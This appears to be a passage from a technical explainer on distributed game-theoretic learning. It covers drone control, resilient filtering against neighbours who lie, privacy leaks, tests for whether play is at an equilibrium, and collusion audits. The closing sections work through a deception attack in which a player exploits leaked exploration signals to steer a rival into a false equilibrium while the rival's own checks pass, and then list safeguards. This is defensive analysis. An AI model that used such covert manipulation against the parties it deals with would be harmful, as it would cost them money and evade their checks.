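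Before play, each drone applies random control inputs and records its response, with some measurement noise. A semidefinite program, the same kind of optimisation problem that produced the monotonicity certificates, then searches for a control rule that works for all dynamics consistent with the record and a known limit on the noise. During play, the drone passes position estimates to its neighbours and uses them to calculate its slope. The controller steers the drone until the slope is zero, after allowing for any fixed requirement such as a set altitude.

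Wang and colleagues prove that the drones' positions converge to the equilibrium if the programs have solutions, the costs are quadratic, the graph is connected with two-way links, there is a single equilibrium and the data are sufficiently varied. The drones must know the pattern of the disturbance, such as the frequencies at which the wind oscillates, but they don't need to know its strength. The programs become harder to solve as the drones affect one another more strongly, because each drone's controller has to outweigh the influence of the others.

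Six simulated drones each had two goals, to be at a target position and to stay near the others at an altitude of 30 metres. Using 50 recorded samples each, they reached the equilibrium with nearly the same errors over time as a controller that knew the exact dynamics. When Wang and colleagues switched off the exchange of estimates, the drones did not reach it. In a second simulation, five rotary-wing aircraft with nonlinear dynamics, constant disturbances and 30 samples each also converged. The measurement noise in both tests was very small, at most 0.001, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work with poor sensors.

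### Neighbours who lie or fail

Salehisadaghiani, Shi and Pavel (2017), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information*, argue that players have a reason to exchange estimates because each lacks information about the others. This explains why a player wants accurate estimates from its neighbours, but not why it would send them accurate estimates.

Suppose firm 2 always tells the others that it produces 32 units. Firms 1 and 3 believe it and settle at 26 and 6. Firm 2 actually produces 24, its best reply to those outputs, and earns 576 instead of 400. Firm 1's profit falls from 900 to 884 and firm 3's from 100 to 84.

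When the market opens, firm 1 expects a price of 36 and sees 44. It knows that some of its information was false, but it cannot tell whether firm 2 lied about its own output or firm 3's figure was wrong. Gadjov and Pavel (2021) point out more generally, in *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting*, that a player's own cost can reveal that someone is sending false information, but usually not who. Broken transmitters and jammed signals have the same effect as lies.

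Their remedy adds a second source of information, an observation graph, which shows whose choices each player can see directly. A drone, for example, can measure the positions of nearby drones without relying on their reports. These observations have to be correct. For choices it cannot see, a player filters its neighbours' reports before averaging them. If up to D neighbours may be unreliable, it discards the D highest reports above its own estimate and the D lowest below it.

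For example, suppose D is 1, a player estimates a distant player's choice at 19, and its neighbours report 18, 20, 21 and 60. It discards 18 and 60 and averages 19, 20 and 21 to get 20. A false report can survive the filter only if it lies between two honest values, so it can only shift the weights among honest values. This requires each honest player to hear from at least 2D + 1 neighbours.

The network must also let true information through the filter. Whenever a group includes everyone who sees a given player's choice directly but leaves out some players, at least one of those left out must hear from 2D + 1 of its members. That player can discard 2D reports and still keep one from inside the group, so the information spreads to everyone. So unless everyone sees a choice directly, at least 2D players besides the one who made it must see it directly. Three firms cannot use the filter, because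 each has only two possible neighbours and the filter needs three.

Gadjov and Pavel prove that play then converges to the exact equilibrium of a strongly monotone game if the step size is small enough. They tested the method on 96 simulated robots, 12 of which added random noise to their messages, and the robots converged. The proof assumes that even the liars follow their payoff gradients and have accurate information, so it does not cover an attacker who moves erratically to cause damage. The random noise in the test is also easier to filter out than a consistent lie such as firm 2's.

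### What shared choices reveal

Firms can often calculate each other's costs even though no firm sends its own. At the equilibrium, each firm's output satisfies xᵢ = price − cᵢ. Anyone who knows the price formula and sees the outputs (30, 20, 10) can work out that the price is 40 and that firm 3's unit cost is 40 − 10 = 30.

On the line, firm 2 can find c₃ sooner than that. In round 1, firm 3 cuts its output from 20 to 19. If firm 2 knows that the step size is 0.1, it can work out that firm 3's slope was −10. The slope is also 100 − 60 − 20 − c₃, so c₃ is 30. Firm 2 is firm 3's only neighbour, so it can also reconstruct the averages firm 3 uses in each later step.

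The equilibrium outputs do not always reveal firm 3's full costs. If firm 3's cost were 60, it would produce nothing while the others produced about 33.3 and 23.3, and they would learn only that its cost is at least 43.3. If its cost per extra unit varied with output, they would learn that cost only at its equilibrium output.

Sharing only the total hides more. Firm 1 then knows only that its rivals produce 30 units together, so it can work out that their costs add up to 2 × 40 − 30 = 50, but not whether the costs are 20 and 30 or 30 and 20. *On Privatizing Equilibrium Computation in Aggregate Games over Networks* (2019) bases its definition of privacy on such games, in which swapping the honest players' cost functions leaves the total unchanged. It also shows that an ordinary algorithm's messages can reveal what the total hides. In the one-number method above, firm 3's estimate after the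 first round is 19, its own output.

Better algorithms can prevent this leak. *Privacy and Robustness Guarantees in Distributed Dynamics for Aggregative Games* (2019) proves, for a restricted class of costs, that someone who sees every message sent under its algorithm cannot uniquely reconstruct a player's private actions, even if all the other players collude. The guarantee covers only the messages, so if the price is public, firms 1 and 2 can still infer total output from it and subtract their own outputs to find firm 3's.

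*Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games* (2026) uses differential privacy, which requires the messages an observer sees to be about equally likely under either of two similar cost functions a player might have. In its algorithm, players round their messages and send them only when certain conditions arise. The guarantee covers only pairs of cost functions that behave similarly around the equilibrium. It can therefore hide how a firm's costs behave at outputs far from equilibrium, but not whether firm 3's unit cost is 30 or 22, because those two costs lead to different equilibria. No algorithm that reaches the exact equilibrium can hide that difference from someone who knows the price formula and sees each firm's final output.

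## Telling whether play has reached an equilibrium, and how failure shows

Play that has stopped changing may be at an equilibrium or may have stalled elsewhere. Players who know the current profile and their own payoff functions can check by each sharing one bit, while players who see only their own rewards need hundreds of trials, and a rival can make those trials give the wrong answer.

### One bit per player

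Each player works out its best reply to the others' current choices. It announces 1 if switching to that reply would gain it no more than an agreed tolerance, and 0 otherwise. If everyone announces 1, the profile is an equilibrium up to that tolerance. At (30, 20, 10), firm 1 sees that its rivals produce 30 units in total, calculates its best reply as 45 − 30/2 = 30, and announces 1. Firms 2 and 3 also announce 1. At (20, 20, 20), with a tolerance of zero, firm 2 announces 1, but firm 1 would rather produce 25 and firm 3 would rather produce 15, so both announce 0.

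Finding an equilibrium can take far more communication than checking one. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) proves that, for a small enough tolerance, two players with N choices each may have to exchange almost N² bits, so they can do little better than send a whole payoff table.

If the equilibrium is mixed, the players must publish their probabilities before anyone can check them. Roughgarden notes that a short description is enough, because every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a short list of choices. *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2013) proves a formula for the length of the list. For two players with a million choices each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, each player needs a list of about 15,000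 entries, which takes about 300,000 bits. A payoff table for the same game has a trillion entries.

All the bits must refer to the same round. In the matching pennies game where play circled, Alice could not gain anything by changing her strategy in round 0, and Bob could gain only about 0.01 by changing his in round 16. If Alice's bit came from round 0 and Bob's from round 16, the check would pass even though play was never near the equilibrium.

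A small tolerance does not guarantee that play is close to the equilibrium. At (20, 20, 20), no firm can gain more than 25 by moving alone, so the profile passes with a tolerance of 25. But firm 1 earns 600 there and 900 at the equilibrium.

### When players see only their rewards

A player who does not know its own payoff function has to try its alternatives and compare the rewards, as in regret testing. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the other players hold their strategies fixed, and the player is testing whether an alternative would earn 0.1 more than the player usually earns.

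1. A reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average of n trials is typically off by at most 0.5/√n.
2. The player concludes that there is a gain if the alternative's average beats its usual average by more than 0.05, halfway between no gain and a gain of 0.1.
3. To be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case, it needs 0.05 to be at least 1.645 typical errors. Solving 1.645 × 0.5/√n = 0.05 gives n ≈ 270.

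The figure of 270 trials assumes that the player already knows its usual average accurately. If it has to estimate both averages, it needs about 540 trials of each. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not rely on the bell curve, raises the 270 and 540 to about 600 and 1,200. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about 27,000 trials, compared with 270 for a gain of 0.1.

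Testing more alternatives takes more rounds. A seller with 99 other prices would get about five false alarms if it tested each at the 5% level. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, it needs about 610 trials of each price, or about 60,000 rounds. A seller who knows its payoff function and sees its rivals' choices can calculate what every price would have earned in each round, so every round tests all the prices.

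Babichenko, Barman and Peretz consider an observer who knows all the payoffs and sees the players' choices, but not the probabilities behind them. They prove that the number of rounds this observer needs to test for an equilibrium grows only with the logarithm of the number of players and choices. For twenty players with two choices each, their guarantee requires about 90,000 rounds to tell an equilibrium from a profile where someone could gain more than 0.1, with a 5% chance of error. With a million choices each, it requires only about twice as many. The test needs a gap like this 0.1 because no finite record can separate an exact equilibrium from a profile that barely misses it.

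Correlated equilibrium is easier to find than Nash equilibrium but can be harder to test for. In some two-player games where each player has m choices, any test for it needs at least √(m/2) rounds, which is far more than log m when m is large.

Checking exactly whether play is an equilibrium is impractical for players who can only look up payoffs one profile at a time. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2013) gives an example in which many players are split into pairs, each pair plays matching pennies, and everyone mixes evenly. Changing one payoff in a single profile can destroy the equilibrium, so an exact check has to look at essentially every profile. With twenty players that is about a million profiles, even though the changed payoff would be worth at most about 0.000002 to that player.

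The test also assumes that the other players keep their strategies fixed. Suppose the player's rewards drift steadily from 0.5 down to 0.4 during the test because its rivals are still learning. If it plays its usual choice in the first half and an equally good alternative in the second, the alternative will seem 0.05 worse. Running the trials of both choices in random order removes this error.

### What an outsider can tell

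A regulator or researcher often sees only the players' choices. If these never change, they reveal almost nothing about the players' costs, because different costs could explain the same choices. The outsider has to see how the players respond when something else changes, such as a price or a tax.

Most records of play are consistent with Nash equilibrium for some set of payoff functions, according to work cited in *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (2015). The paper tests a narrower hypothesis, that the players are at an equilibrium of a game with a concave potential, which a record can more easily contradict. It applies the test to electricity use in ten zones of Ontario over 79 days. No zone's record matched that of a consumer maximising its own payoff independently, and only six were close enough that measurement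 noise could explain the difference. Together, however, the ten records fit a potential game. This is modest evidence, since a fit shows only that such a game could have produced the data.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| What play looks like | Likely causes | What public play alone shows | Assumption to re-examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cycling | Opposed interests, or everyone replying at once | Current choices have not settled, though their average may be near an equilibrium | That the game has a potential or is strongly monotone, and that players take turns |
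| Growing oscillation | Steps that are too large, or a game that makes play spiral | Play moves away from any equilibrium inside the cycle | The slope bounds and number of players used to set the step size |
| Different endpoints from different starts | Several equilibria, or steps that shrank too soon | Some endpoint is not an equilibrium, or there are several | Strong monotonicity |
| Low regret without settling | A rule that controls only long-run totals | That choices keep changing; measuring regret also requires the player's payoffs | That low regret is a good enough goal |
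| Standstill | An equilibrium, or steps that have become tiny | Nothing, until conditions change | That the step sizes add up to infinity |

**Cycling.** Players keep changing their choices both in a cycle and at a mixed equilibrium, but at a mixed equilibrium their past choices do not help predict the next one. If past choices do help, the players are not drawing independently from fixed probabilities. Waiting longer may not end a cycle. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) proves that, under a common family of low-regret rules, only strict equilibria attract play from nearby with high probability. Players using these rules may therefore never settle in a game that has only mixed equilibria. Play is more likely to cycle in games with low potentialness, and Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that in purely harmonic games, play under a standard rule keeps returning close to its earlier positions.

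If oscillations grow, the number of rounds in each cycle helps to identify the cause. When the three firms use steps that are too large, their total output is too high in one round and too low in the next. In matching pennies with small steps, one cycle took about 63 rounds. Halving the step size gives a clearer answer. Swings caused by steps that are too large die out once the step is below the threshold, whereas those in matching pennies only grow more slowly.

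When play ends at different points, the one-bit check can show whether the game has several equilibria or play stopped too early. If two endpoints both pass with a tolerance of zero, the game has at least two equilibria, so it cannot be strongly monotone unless the players share a limit such as the port's capacity. If an endpoint fails, play stopped too early and strong monotonicity may still hold.

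Players can have zero regret and still be able to gain by changing some of their moves. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example based on rock-paper-scissors, in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. Suppose Alice and Bob alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors. Each averages 0. Always playing rock would also have averaged 0, and always playing paper or scissors would have averaged much less, so both have zero regret. Yet whenever Alice plays paper, Bob plays scissors, and she would gain 2 by playing rock instead. Theorists call such a record a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by committing to one fixed choice throughout.

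Play with low regret can still be very poor. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that in some congestion games, low-regret rules can make every player use a strictly dominated choice in every round, meaning a choice that some alternative beats whatever the other players do. Their average regret over T rounds still shrinks in proportion to 1/T, because the players switch among several bad choices and no single alternative beats all of them. The proof uses rules chosen to produce this failure, so it shows that low regret can accompany bad play, but not that it usually does.

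A stricter measure uses the gains that regret matching tracks, such as what a player would have gained by playing rock every time it played paper. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes that regulators audit sellers with such a measure, called calibrated regret. The audit uses a seller's prices, its sales and the probabilities with which it chose each price. The paper constructs a market where one seller manipulates another into charging prices above the competitive level for a constant share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than in a correlated equilibrium, yet both have low ordinary regret.

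The audit is weaker when the regulator does not know the seller's costs. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, sellers with high prices failed when the regulator allowed only a narrow range of costs around the true one, but passed when the range extended far above it. This is because high prices can be an equilibrium for sellers with higher costs. For example, when the three firms shared their coin flips, they settled near (16.7, 13.3, 10) at a price of 60, which would be an equilibrium if their unit costs were 43.3, 46.7 and 50 instead of 10, 20 and 30.

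Play can come to a standstill far from equilibrium and still look to an outsider as if it has converged. Suppose the three firms start at (20, 20, 20) and use a step size of 0.1/t² in round t. These step sizes add up to only about 0.16, so play stops near (21.6, 20, 18.4), with firms 1 and 3 still more than eight units from equilibrium.

A known change in conditions can expose firms that have stopped moving only because their steps have shrunk. If a tax adds 4 to every firm's unit cost, each slope falls by 4 and each equilibrium output falls by 1 unit. With a fixed step of 0.1, each firm's output in the next round would be 0.4 units lower than without the tax. After 100 rounds with the shrinking steps, it would be only 0.00004 units lower. Firms that barely react to the tax would barely react to a profitable opportunity either, so their stillness doesn't show whether they are at an equilibrium.

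### A false equilibrium that looks real

In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, the October 2026 paper on leaked coin flips, Tang and colleagues show that play can also converge smoothly to the wrong point. They study two players in a strongly monotone game who see only their own costs. The deceiver's signal about the victim's random direction may be noisy, distorted or missing in some rounds. The deceiver multiplies it by the size of the experiments, δ, and by a number c before adding it to its own experiment, and otherwise follows the ordinary rule. If each player chooses one number, the victim's slope estimate is on average

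(true slope) + c · Γ · (effect of the deceiver's choice on the victim's cost),

apart from an error that shrinks with δ. Γ measures how closely the signal follows the victim's direction. Because of the extra term, play moves to a point where the victim's distorted slope and the deceiver's true slope are both zero. Tang and colleagues call this point a deceptive Nash equilibrium.

Play provably converges near this point if |c| · |Γ| · L is less than m, where m is the strong monotonicity constant and L limits how fast the deceiver's effect on the victim's cost can change. The convergence rate is of the same order as without deception, so slow learning would not reveal the deceiver.

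The deceiver can shift an equilibrium inside the allowed range only if its choice affects the victim's cost there. To benefit from the shift, it also needs the victim's choice to affect its own cost, and the two effects must satisfy a condition that links them through the slopes of the game. A small c of the right sign can then lower the deceiver's cost.

In the simulated game, two players each divide their demand between two resources. The deceiver intercepts a noisy version of the victim's direction in 75% of rounds and uses c = 0.8. Lower costs are better. The victim's figures below follow from the paper's cost formula.

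| | True equilibrium | Deceptive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's demand | (0.67, 2.00) | (0.48, 1.44) |
| Deceiver's demand | (2.67, 1.00) | (2.76, 1.26) |
| Victim's cost | −4.44 | −3.68 |
| Deceiver's cost | −8.11 | −9.26 |

The deceiver's result improves by about 1.15, or 14%, and the victim's worsens by about 17%. These figures come from one stylised game, so they do not predict the size of the effect in a real market.

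### Why the victim's own check passes

In the three-firm version of this attack, firm 2 copies firm 1's coin flips and play settles near (17.1, 24.3, 14.3). Firm 1 tests its position by producing 2 units more and 2 units less, and each time firm 2 moves by the same amount in the same direction. Firm 1 earns about 580 on average either way, compared with 588 if it stays put, so it concludes that it has no reason to move, and more trials would only make it more certain.

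If firm 2 held its output fixed, firm 1 could raise its profit to about 661 by producing 25.7 units. Firms 2 and 3 really are making their best replies, so all three checks pass even though the profile is not an equilibrium.

Firm 1 would notice the problem if it knew the price formula and its own cost and saw its rivals' average total output of 38.6, because it could then calculate its best reply. If it instead estimated the price formula from its own trials, it would repeat the mistake. The price falls by 4 when the firm adds 2 units, so it would conclude that demand is twice as steep as it is. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effect between two sellers who set prices. The victim overestimates how much buyers dislike the deceiver's product and raises its own price. The deceiver's profit rises and the victim's falls.

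### Safeguards

The attack works only if the deceiver's signal is correlated with the experiment the victim actually carries out. Tang and colleagues simulated three ways to break this link:

- **Delay:** the deceiver receives the signal one round late, when the victim has already drawn a new direction.
- **Mask:** after the leak, the victim privately reverses its direction with probability 1/2. The deceiver's copy then matches the real direction half the time and opposes it half the time, so the bias averages out.
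- **Refresh:** after the leak, the victim draws a new direction.

In each case, play returned to the neighbourhood of the true equilibrium. They leave a thorough study of defences to future work.

Random exploration alone does not protect players from deception. In the 2024 paper, players explore by following regular waves, and a deceiver needs to know only the victim's frequency. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (2025) replaces the waves with random exploration, which the deceiver must measure in real time. The 2026 attack needs only an imperfect signal that sometimes arrives before the deceiver acts. The victim's random draws must therefore stay secret until everyone has moved. A market can help ensure this by collecting all bids or orders before it reveals any.

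A player who sees its rivals' choices can also look for copying directly. If firm 2 isn't copying, firm 1's coin flips should be unrelated to firm 2's output. If firm 2 adds each of firm 1's flips to its own, the correlation is about 0.7, while chance alone typically produces about 0.2 over 30 rounds. Firm 1 could detect the copying in a few dozen rounds, long before it could learn its own slope accurately.
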